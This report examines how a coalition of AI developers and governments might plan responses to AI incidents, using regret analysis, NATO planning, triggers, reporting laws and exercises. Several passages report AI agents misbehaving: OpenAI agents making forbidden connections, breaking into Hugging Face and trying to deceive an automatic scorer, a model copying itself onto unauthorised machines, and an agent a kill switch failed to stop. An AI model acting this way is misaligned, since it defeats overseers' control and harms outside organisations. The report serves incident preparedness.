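Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, planners choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Here that is the general package, which three of the four members also want.

### If general measures work less well than expected

Suppose exercises show that the general package is worth only 40 points in every kind of incident, less than members had hoped. Every member now scores it at 40 and prefers a specific package. Developer A wants containment (52), Developer B and Government C want the cyber package (44 and 59), and Government D wants the biological one (50). The general package's greatest regret rises to 40, but that is still far below 75, so planners following the minimax regret rule would still choose it.

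| Benefit of the general package in every kind of incident | Members who rank it first | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | All four | General |
| 55 | A, B and D | General |
| 51 | B and D | General |
| 45 | B | General |
| 40 | None | General |

Under this rule, the coalition would choose the general package even if it were worth only 6 points in every kind of incident, because a regret of 74 is still less than 75. This is because the calculation leaves out the members' weights. If all four members shared Government C's weights, they would all agree that the cyber package was worth 59 and the general one 40, but a coalition bound by the rule would still have to choose the general package.

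A member could also manipulate the result by adding an option. Suppose that, with the original benefits, Government D proposes an ambitious biological programme worth 130 points in a biological incident and nothing in any other. The programme would not be chosen, because its greatest regret is 80, but adding it raises the general package's greatest regret to 80 as well. The ordinary biological package would then be chosen because its greatest regret, 75, is the lowest. Members should therefore fix the list of options before anyone calculates regret.

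The general package might still be a reasonable compromise at 40 points, since the members don't all want the same alternative. To test this, planners can use each member's own weights to calculate how far each package falls short of that member's favourite, then find the package with the smallest maximum shortfall. The maximum is 19 points for the general package, for Government C, and 23 for the cyber package, for Developer A. The general package wins narrowly, but it would lose to the cyber package if the general package's benefit fell below 36. If everyone shared Government C's weights, the cyber package would win. The test assumes that a point is worth the same to every member.

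The case for a general package depends mainly on how well its measures work across different kinds of incident. American planners found that most of their capabilities were useful in every emergency, and most of the AI pilot's decision rules favoured coordination. But a capability can count as useful whether it provides 55 points of benefit or 10. Regret is more useful for finding where a plan could go badly wrong than for making the final choice.

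### How NATO shares out its targets

NATO has long planned together despite its members' different fears. Allies near Russia worry most about an invasion, while those in the south have more often concentrated on managing crises outside NATO territory. NATO (2017) describes its pool of forces as tailored to the security concerns of all allies. NATO (2025) calls its approach "threat/risk-informed, capability-based", and sets out five steps that take four years:

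1. **Political guidance.** Allies agree on how many operations, of what size and kind, they should be able to carry out together.
2. **Requirements.** NATO's two strategic commands turn this guidance into a single list of the capabilities needed.
3. **Targets.** Planners divide the list into a package of targets for each ally.
4. **Implementation.** NATO helps allies to meet their targets, for example through multinational projects.
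5. **Review.** Twice in each cycle, NATO staff assess every ally's plans and the risks that any shortfalls create.

Deni's 2020 study for the US Army War College, *Security Threats, American Pressure, and the Role of Key Personnel*, explains how planners carry out the third step. They apply the principles of "fair burden sharing" and "reasonable challenge", and consider each ally's wealth, so that no ally has to provide more than its budget and forces can reasonably support. They then consult each government, and the allies examine every package together.

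An ally cannot veto its own package if all the others approve it, an arrangement known as "consensus minus one". But it needs only one other ally to object on its behalf, and some allies have traded such favours, especially over expensive technology. NATO also cannot force a government to deliver its package, because it has no power to make members raise taxes, spend on defence or conscript their citizens (Lapsley and Vandier, 2025, *Why NATO’s Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance for decades*).

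Portugal came close to blocking its NATO targets in early 2017. It had lined up several allies to object on its behalf, and American diplomats suggested abandoning the meeting to avoid setting a precedent. During the lunch break, NATO staff appealed to the Portuguese delegation for solidarity. The delegation followed its strict orders not to concede, but it agreed not to ask other allies for support, so the targets stood. The other allies also refrained from seeking such support that year, and for the first time since the Cold War every target was assigned to an ally.

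Deni attributes this success to three things. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise of Islamic State in 2014 made allies more willing to contribute. The United States pressed them to do more, and its delegation said it would not take on targets that others rejected. NATO's staff also developed a more rigorous and open way of comparing burdens, and gave allies more time to deliver by extending the medium-term planning period from 15 years to 19. Deni drew on interviews and other communications with 25 people close to the process, many of them NATO staff, who may have overstated their own influence.

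Including everyone's concerns also had a drawback for NATO, because its list of requirements had to grow. In 2015 it turned its attention back to defending its territory against Russia but did not scale back its plans for crises elsewhere, so the list had to cover both.

NATO made a clearer choice in the planning cycle that set new targets in 2025. According to Lapsley and Vandier, it gave priority to collective defence and assigned allies roles in specific defence plans, while keeping some forces for operations elsewhere. It also aimed to reduce the American share of the targets. Like the US Department of Defense a few years earlier, NATO moved back towards planning against a named opponent once most of its members saw the same danger.

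### Whether NATO's allies deliver

NATO allies have found it easier to accept targets than to meet them. After 2017, some southern European allies were slow to plan the heavy infantry brigades NATO had asked for, partly because the brigades did not fit their national priorities. One ally said it could produce an initial force with 24 months' notice, which Deni considers an indefinite delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026), NATO officials reportedly judged in 2024 that allies could supply no more than 5% of the air defences needed to protect central and eastern Europe from a full-scale attack. UK Defence Journal reports that in June 2026 a NATO official was still frustrated that nations were failing to deliver the equipment their plans required.

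Outsiders cannot properly check the record because each country's plan is classified (Euronews, 2025), so public debate concentrates on spending. Lawrence (2024), in *Burden Sharing*, argues that spending as a share of national income is a poor guide to military strength because it measures input, not output. Greece, for example, regularly spends more than 2% of GDP on defence, but Deni found that about 70% of its defence budget went to personnel.

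Even the spending figures need checking. NATO's March 2026 estimates showed every ally reaching 2% of GDP in 2025, but by July its published figures put Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic below that level, according to RMF24's *Polska w czołówce, USA poniżej progu. Opublikowano dane o wydatkach w NATO*. John (2026) reports in *Nato allies struggle to meet defence spending targets before summit* that NATO officials had questioned the three countries' claims and asked them to resubmit their figures.

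Allies' defence spending still largely tracks how threatened they feel. They agreed in 2025 to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, and five are expected to reach that level in 2026, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). RMF24 lists them as Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece, the first four of which border Russia. John reports that Britain, France and Italy are struggling to find the money. One explanation, from a 2020 article Becker co-wrote, is that national and regional political economies shape allies' strategies when they disagree about threats. A shared process can therefore assign duties to members who weigh threats differently, but it does not make them equally willing to pay.

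NATO also has advantages that an AI coalition may lack. Its members are all governments, a treaty commits them to one another's defence, and the strongest member has spent decades pressing the others to contribute.

### The case for uniting around one threat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, argues instead in *The Coalition* (2025) that rivals come to cooperate when they face the same urgent danger. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and the Western Allies fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI believes that the United States and China could likewise set aside their rivalry if they came to see superintelligence as a threat to both.

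MIRI contrasts these coalitions with NATO, which exists mainly to deter an attack. It thinks deterrence would fail against superintelligence because some powerful actors would pursue the technology regardless of the danger. A coalition would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. That would be costly, but countries have accepted enormous costs when frightened enough. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP.

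NATO's history partly supports this argument. Good procedures helped, but they were not enough on their own. According to Deni, allies accepted their targets fairly easily during most of the Cold War because of the Soviet threat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, there were regularly targets that no ally took on until 2017, by which time the allies again shared a worry about Russia.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. MIRI lists only coalitions that formed, not rivals who faced a common danger and failed to unite, so its list cannot show how often a shared threat is enough. The members of those coalitions could also see the enemy's army, whereas MIRI concedes that people could object that the threat from superintelligence is not clear, external or possible to defeat. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer with time, but a coalition that waits for that may have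 little time left to prepare.

MIRI also allows for some disagreement between governments. In one future it finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has just enough doubt to hesitate.

How much agreement members need depends on what they are trying to do. They would probably need a strong shared conviction about the danger to halt AI development, because the sacrifices would be so large, but they can set up a contact line without that conviction. A coalition could begin with general measures, then use the working relationships it had built to negotiate something more demanding if its members later came to fear the same threat.

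### Keeping a reluctant member

In the worked example, Government C would prefer the cyber package. The other members could try to keep C in the coalition by letting it add its own measures, compensating it, or setting aside money for specific threats.

With a common core and optional additions, every member pays for the general package and Government C buys extra cyber measures. If these additions raised the benefit in a cyber incident from 55 to 65, Government C's score would rise from 54 to 61, above the 59 it would get from the cyber package. The other members would each gain two to five points without paying for the additions, so they might wait for Government C to buy measures they would otherwise have helped to fund.

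NATO made a related arrangement with Spain in June 2025, when Spain accepted its capability targets but not the proposed level of spending. NATO's secretary general, Rutte (2025), confirmed that Spain could choose its own path to the targets, with a review in 2029. Spain's prime minister, Sánchez (2025), promised to meet them in full and on time "regardless of the share of GDP that it entails". Fortune (2025) reported that Spain planned to spend 2.1% of GDP, while NATO had said the targets required 3.5%. Holding a member to results instead of spending is sensible if someone checks the results, but an AI coalition would need to check them much sooner than four years later.

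Side payments are useful when a member loses from the common choice. If the group chooses the general package over the cyber one, Government C loses five points, while Developer A gains 25, Developer B nine and Government D 23. The three that gain could reduce Government C's share of the bill and still be better off. NATO already departs from a strict formula in its common budget. Lawrence reports that the United States pays 22%, about half of what its national income would imply. But members who want a discount may exaggerate their reluctance. Collecting members' weights before anyone discusses the bill, as with their first risk estimates, would make this harder.

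A reserve lets members postpone part of the decision. If the coalition holds back a fifth of its budget, the general package's benefits fall to 44, 40 and 44. If members learn in time which threat is coming, they can spend the reserve on it and gain 25 points in that kind of incident. Every member would favour a reserve if they thought the chance of a timely warning was above about 43%. Government C would prefer this arrangement to the cyber package only if it thought the chance was at least 63%.

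A reserve does not help with measures that take years to develop, such as vaccines. Members also need to agree in advance on the indicator that will trigger the release of the money, or they will have the same argument about threats again with less time to resolve it.

The best remedy depends on why the member is holding out. If Government C expects more cyberattacks than the others do, a reserve lets everyone wait for evidence. If it simply has more to lose from them, optional additions let it pay for extra protection. If it objects because the common plan would hurt its own industry, the others may have to compensate it.

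How much the other members should offer Government C depends on whether they can manage without it. If Government C can contribute only money, the others can buy a smaller general package without it. If it is the only member with legal power over most of the data centres, they cannot replace it, and Government C will know that when it negotiates.

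## Assigning duties, authority and triggers

Once members have agreed on a package, they need to decide who will carry out each measure, what authority that party will have, and what condition will trigger the measure. A cloud company that has practised disconnecting machines may still hesitate if it is unsure whether its customer contract allows this, or whether someone else is already dealing with the problem.

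### Who acts, and who acts if they cannot

The table shows one way to divide the work when an unreleased model copies itself onto rented machines.

| Duty | Who acts first | Authority | Who acts if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, from its logs | Control of its own systems | The cloud company, or an organisation under attack |
| Notification | The developer | A reporting law or the coalition agreement | Whoever else finds the model |
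| Containment | The cloud company | Its contract with the customer | A government that can order it to act |
| Attribution | A joint technical team | Members' written consent to share evidence | Police or intelligence agencies |
| Recovery | Each organisation, for its own systems | Ownership | Outside specialists whom the coalition has hired in advance |

A cloud company can suspend a customer quickly if the contract permits it, so members could add a standard suspension clause to their contracts before any incident. A government order takes longer, but it also binds a company that refuses to help. Such an order generally applies only within the country that issues it, so if the machines are abroad, the coalition needs a second government to act.

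The backup also needs to know when to act. For example, if the cloud company has not confirmed the disconnection within 30 minutes, the plan could require a named duty officer in a government agency to issue the order. A fixed handover like this still works when the first member caused the incident and does not want to disclose it.

Attribution can usually wait until the harm has stopped, and a hasty accusation can start a second crisis. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that governments use a technical channel to exchange limited evidence before they publicly blame anyone abroad. The British think tank Chatham House favours joint attribution by several countries because it sends a stronger political signal. It also cites the dispute over the origins of Covid-19, where weak evidence led to political division and conspiracy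 theories.

### Commitments that do not need a date

Developers already use if-then commitments to decide when to add safeguards. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, then its developer will strengthen security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor it in real time.

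Such a commitment specifies what members will do without predicting when, so it suits members who disagree about timing. Suppose that pausing a test programme would cost a developer $50 million. A developer that sees a 2% chance of having to pause next year has an expected cost of $1 million, while one that sees a 40% chance has an expected cost of $20 million. The sceptical developer can sign because its expected cost is low, and the worried one can sign because it expects the commitment to matter.

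But the sceptic has little reason to prepare. It has to pay for monitoring and trained staff whether or not the trigger is met. If it is met, the sceptic faces the full $50 million cost and has a strong incentive to call the test result a fluke. Members therefore need to agree in advance which test counts, how often to repeat it, and who outside the company will judge the result.

Competition makes the promise harder to keep. Isaak Mengesha, the lead author of the August pilot, notes in an earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), that Anthropic allowed for weakening its safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without them. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to make slowing down depend on its rivals' measures.

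A developer can reasonably argue that stopping alone would lose it customers and might do little for safety, because others would build much the same model. But if every developer waits for the others, none will stop, even if all would prefer to stop together.

A coalition could write a commitment that takes effect only once all the leading developers have signed it and that requires them all to pause on the same trigger, so none would have to go first. Outsiders would still have to check that the developers had actually paused, and the arrangement would offer little protection against a strong developer that never signed.

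### When nobody knows where the danger begins

For most AI dangers, nobody knows at what point a model becomes too dangerous. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg described a laboratory game they had used to study a similar problem in climate policy. Groups of ten players decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and everyone lost money if the group contributed too little. In one version, players knew that the group needed 150 tokens. In another, they knew only that the target was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

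Groups usually cooperated well enough to avoid the loss when they knew the target, but cooperation collapsed when the target was uncertain. According to Mengesha, experiments of this kind show that uncertainty about either the location or the consequences of a threshold has this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg found the effect only for uncertainty about the location. Their players still cooperated when they knew the target but were unsure how much they would lose by missing it.

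A simplified calculation shows why the location matters. Suppose a token costs a player €1, and each player loses €30 if the group falls short. If the target is 150 tokens and the other nine players have given 135, the last player can spend €15 to avoid losing €30. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one extra token within that range lowers the chance of a loss by one percentage point. That is worth €3 to the group but only 30 cents to the player who pays €1 for it, so each player is tempted to hold back.

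With these stakes, the temptation disappears if the range is narrower than 30 tokens, because each token then reduces the player's own expected loss by more than €1. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in a later experiment, published in 2014. Groups often avoided the loss when the uncertainty was small, but almost always failed to do so when it was large.

The numbers do not apply directly to AI. The players were students with equal stakes who all accepted that the threshold existed and knew the odds. Members of an AI coalition differ greatly in wealth and power, and some doubt that there is a threshold at all. But they can also watch one another for years and refuse to do business with a member that cheats, advantages the students lacked. The experiments still give a reason to expect trouble if members promise only to stop "before AI becomes too dangerous".

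A coalition can replace the unknown threshold with a line that everyone can observe, such as a model completing a particular simulated attack. Speed limits work similarly, since nobody knows the exact speed at which a given driver will crash. Players who missed the target in the game lost money automatically, but a developer that slightly exceeds the agreed line may suffer no harm, so the coalition has to set its own penalty for crossing it.

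### Triggers based on capabilities, events and consequences

A trigger can depend on what a model can do, what people observe it doing, or the harm that follows.

Capability triggers can work before anything has gone wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says they are popular because developers can evaluate a model's capabilities more easily than its risk. But many are still loosely defined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that the thresholds in use remained largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and that they differ between developers. A capability trigger can also miss a model with modest capabilities that someone has connected to important systems without proper controls.

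The July attack on Hugging Face shows the difference between triggers based on events and triggers based on consequences. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A trigger based on that event could have made the company act about six weeks before the attack, while one that required damage to another organisation would not have applied until July.

Event triggers produce more false alarms, though. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents a week and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 50 false alarms. If it also catches one real incident, only about 2% of the alarms are real. A rule that shut down the whole programme after every alarm would not last long. Members can avoid this by requiring easy steps first and disruptive ones only after stronger evidence, as in this illustrative set of triggers.

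| Observed event | Who must act | Required action | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a forbidden connection | Developer | Review the agent's records within an hour | The review finds no wider problem |
| Agents enter another organisation's systems | Developer | Pause the agents at once and notify the organisation within 24 hours | An outside evaluator confirms that the repaired controls work |
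| A model runs on machines that its operator has not authorised | Cloud company | Disconnect the machines within two hours | The company has checked them for remaining copies |

### Deciding when other countries should act

An incident that one company can handle may not need an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding. Assessors work through them in order:

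1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it involves military use?
3. Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model itself? If so, assessors escalate immediately.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, they assess the whole group together.
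5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm, the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessors then escalate the incident so that countries coordinate a response, issue an alert to share information or offer support, or discard the incident. The third criterion does not depend on confirmed harm. It is modeled on the International Health Regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. An OpenAI official using these criteria in July would have had good grounds to escalate as soon as the company understood what its agents were doing.

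The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two led to alerts. In one of these, security researchers got into an exposed database holding 1.5 million login tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

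That last result points to a problem with asking first whether an AI is involved. Hospital staff who find an intruder in their network may not know for days whether it is a person or an AI agent. A coalition could keep such cases open under a temporary label instead of discarding them.

The fourth criterion covers harms that look small individually. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Gomez and colleagues argue that a single image might rate as a moderate harm while millions together are a severe one. But their account of the scoring is inconsistent. They report that the images reached the "severe" level once assessors grouped them, but also that the case did not reach that level in any single category of harm. The same team designed and tested the criteria, so other assessors might get different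 results.

Some harms never become a distinct event. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that fires whenever such harm exists would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses rise above an agreed level. Developers would first have to define the harm in the same way and collect enough data to establish its normal level.

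Developers cannot detect everything themselves. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them, so a coalition needs a way to receive reports from both.

### Which reporting laws apply

Several laws already require developers to report incidents, though two of the best-known duties have little or no practical effect yet. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

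| Law | Status | Who receives reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on rules for high-risk systems that start in December 2027 | National authorities or the AI Office | 15 days in most cases |
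| California's SB 53 | In force | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The state Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their providers' obligations. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 73 itself, for which older summaries often give a start date of August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did. But few developers, if any, can have a duty to report under Article 73 before the definition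 of high-risk systems applies. The Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 in late July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 55 therefore matters more now for the largest developers. It requires them to track and report serious incidents and possible remedies, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this separate duty.

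Both of California's time limits start when the developer discovers the incident or the imminent danger, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's new AI office will be able to accept federal rules as an alternative reporting standard, according to Davis Polk. This could spare developers some duplicate reports.

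Many dangerous events fall outside these laws. Gomez and colleagues found that most of the reporting duties in the EU AI Act and SB 53 begin only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but probably not what the thieves do next, so it may not know that it has to report until it is too late to stop them. The main exception in SB 53 is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It is debatable whether this would cover the July agents, which mainly tried to deceive an automatic scorer.

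A coalition agreement can fill the gap by requiring members to report the theft itself. It should also use the shortest legal deadline that applies to any member, so no member has to run two reporting systems.

### What the recipient can do with a report

A report is useful in an emergency only if it reaches someone who can act on it. According to IRMI, a New York report will include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. A regulator can use these details to start an inquiry, but a cloud company trying to stop a model needs to know which machines are running it and how to recognise it. The coalition therefore needs a second, technical form that goes straight to the companies involved.

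The California Office of Emergency Services must report to the state legislature every year from January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reports may help lawmakers spot a pattern, but the duty to report does not by itself give the office a way to stop a model in another state.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the 2026 regulation, it can order the company to provide access to a system and keep relevant data. It can also inspect premises in the EU, restrict or withdraw a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

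These powers still leave gaps for a coalition. Inspectors cannot enter a data centre in the United States. It is unclear how far the powers reach an internal research model never sold in Europe, such as the one behind most of the July attack. The European Union also limits the use of information the AI Office collects with these powers to the purposes of the AI Act, so lawyers would need to establish before an incident whether officials could pass it to a cloud company or a foreign government.

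For every type of report, members can list who will read it, what actions that person can order, and whom that person must contact if they lack the power to act. Faster reporting will not help much if no one on the list can stop the harm.

### Arrangements to set up in advance

Mengesha argues that developers' policies focus on preventing incidents and include little about how organisations would respond together. He calls this the coordination gap, and proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to reduce it. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside.

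Comparing the plans could reveal problems that no member would notice alone. Suppose a cloud company plans to disconnect machines when a government orders it to, and the government plans to give that order after the developer confirms that the model is dangerous. The developer plans to examine the machines before confirming this, but the cloud company will release them only on a government order. All three would then be stuck waiting for one another, even though each plan looks sensible on its own.

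Mengesha thinks openness about such plans may improve coordination considerably, even without legal commitments. This is plausible for members who want to cooperate and only need to know what the others will do, but less so for expensive actions, such as withdrawing a profitable model. He suggests backing these with financial bonds that a member would lose if it failed to act on its declared trigger. Someone would have to rule on whether the trigger had been met, and a company with a large bond at stake would probably dispute the ruling.

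Nobody has yet tested the registry, but other fields use some of its parts. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. Both systems developed over decades, whereas an AI coalition may have to start before it has much experience of serious incidents.

Chatham House recommends that governments also draft agreements before a crisis, to avoid negotiating from scratch during one. Its main example is a US-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, designed to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The draft existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. Drafters of an AI agreement would settle its main obligations and language in advance, leave some parts adaptable to the crisis, and rely on existing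 bodies to enforce it.

The ozone case shows that a ready draft can save time, but its negotiators were planning a gradual reduction rather than responding to an emergency lasting hours. Their governments had also already worked together under the Montreal Protocol since the 1980s. Chatham House accepts that whether any draft is used will depend on political will at the time, so it also suggests steps that need no new treaty. Examples include extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, or basing rapid-response teams in the international network of AI safety institutes.

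Such agreements often refer to "red lines", meaning risks or behaviour that nobody should accept. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on discussions among experts, links them to incident monitoring, which can supply the evidence needed to refine and enforce them. A coalition could start with a provisional line and revise it as incident reports come in.

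*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), an earlier proposal by the historian and former US official Philip Zelikow and three co-authors, went further. It called for the United States and its allies to build a joint security effort to assess the most serious AI threats and prepare defences. Close allies already have secure channels and some experience of sharing intelligence, so they could probably start sooner than a wider group. But they could not order a data centre in China to disconnect a model, so they would still need a channel to governments outside the alliance.

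### Secrets, rivals and free riders

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint pause by developers could look like such an agreement. Sharing the network address of an attacking agent carries much less legal risk than discussing release dates. To reduce that risk, members can keep commercial plans out of the coalition's meetings, have a government or neutral coordinator decide when a trigger has been met, and ask competition authorities to review the rules before anyone uses them.

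An agent's records may also reveal trade secrets, such as how its developer trains or tests models. During an incident, other members often need only a short answer, such as whether the attacking agents belong to that developer. An independent team could inspect the records on the developer's premises and share only that answer. Governments can similarly protect classified information by telling a cloud company which addresses to block without explaining how they found them. The company has to trust the warning, so members should agree who will pay if it is wrong.

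Chatham House advises companies to begin by sharing information that has no implications for competition or national security. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the information responders need most urgently will often be sensitive, so the rules for sharing it have to exist before an incident.

Free riding is harder to solve with careful drafting. Mengesha points out that the benefits of preparation spread across society while a few organisations bear most of the cost. Suppose a standby team costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million in expected losses, shared equally by ten members. Each member gains $1 million, so none would pay for the team alone. If all ten split the bill equally, each pays $200,000 and the group comes out $8 million ahead.

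A member that refuses to pay still gets its $1 million of protection. The others could stop sending it warnings, but an incident that spread through its systems might then reach theirs. It is safer to keep the warnings free and use other incentives. Mengesha suggests, for example, that governments could buy AI services only from developers that contribute, or give contributors better access to publicly funded computing power.

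### Emergency powers that end

Some responses require a government to overrule a company, and officials may be slow to give up that power afterwards. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, warned that many US states define emergencies broadly enough to let a governor restrict movement or take over private property in response to an AI incident. During the Covid-19 pandemic, courts and voters limited emergency powers only after governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

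Cato wants legislators to set limits on emergency powers before an AI emergency happens. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

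Chatham House gives more weight to speed and recommends contingency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to scrutiny by the courts. Speed conflicts mainly with requiring independent findings, which could take days when a shutdown has to happen within hours. Legislators could let officials order a narrow 48-hour shutdown when an agreed observable event occurs, such as a model spreading across unauthorised machines. Officials would need an independent finding, and then the legislature's approval, to extend the order. The affected company could challenge the order in court from the start.

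These limits also help keep members in the coalition. A developer is more likely to accept a shutdown power if it knows which machines officials can reach and when the order will expire. Governments have a similar interest when another government asks for a shutdown of machines on their territory. Expiry can be dangerous if dormant copies of the model remain, so the cloud company would still have to check the machines before reconnecting them.

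## Testing the plan and revising it

A plan can give every member a duty and still fail because a shutdown tool doesn't work, a duty officer is asleep, or nobody imagined the incident that occurs. Members can find many of these faults early by rehearsing their response and testing the plan on scenarios it wasn't designed around. They also need to agree in advance on what would make them revise it.

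### Three ways to rehearse

Suppose the cloud companies in a coalition have promised to disconnect 10,000 machines within two hours of a verified request. Members could test that promise in three ways.

In a tabletop exercise, staff from each member talk through an incident while a facilitator reveals events one at a time. This takes a few hours and puts no systems at risk. It is good at exposing conflicts between plans, such as when a cloud company waits for a government order while the government waits for the developer's evidence. But it doesn't test whether staff can carry out the steps they describe, such as shutting down the machines within two hours.

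In a functional drill, staff carry out the task on real equipment, with a harmless program in place of the dangerous model. They learn how long the work takes and whether the tool can handle 10,000 machines. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A drill would have revealed a broken switch, but it might not have revealed that the agent could get around a working switch, because a harmless program does not resist.

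An unannounced test shows whether people respond to a request they aren't expecting. The coordinator might send one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and tell only one person at the company beforehand, who can stop the test before it cuts off a paying customer. Everyone else should treat the request as real until told otherwise, because staff who get used to tests may ignore a genuine alert.

Passing a single test is weak evidence that a company can reliably meet the deadline. A company that meets it only 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing one test, but only a 17% chance of passing five in a row, if the attempts are independent. Members can repeat a message to a duty officer every month, but they will probably run the full disconnection only once or twice a year, so they should have less confidence in that result.

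### What governments and AI companies have rehearsed

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours working through how they would share information and respond together. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Defense and Justice Departments, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services.

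A second exercise that year brought in companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure and tested a draft handbook for cooperation between government and industry. CISA published the finished handbook in January 2025. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers the first exercise's scenario for others to reuse. The agency's accounts of the exercises describe what the participants discussed but do not measure how well they would have performed.

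The first exercise simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, and several of the companies described it as practice against attackers. But *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports a 2021 analysis of 169 recorded AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. The analysis drew on news coverage of older systems, so the percentage may not hold for today's agents, but it was available before anyone designed the exercise.

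The handbook defines an incident as something that threatens an AI system, other systems that the AI enables or creates, or the information on them. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon kept this definition for attacks on AI, and their guidance on misuse and malfunction was still a proposal. According to NIST, the workshop's panellists included a representative of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into that company two months later. The October 2026 guide from three US agencies covers incidents in which agents act without instructions, but it came nearly two and a half years after the first exercise.

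Another simulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, came closer to what happened. Participants from industry, universities and think tanks had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI developer. Signs of foreign interference appeared as the scenario went on. This is useful practice for a coalition, whose members may face the same ambiguity.

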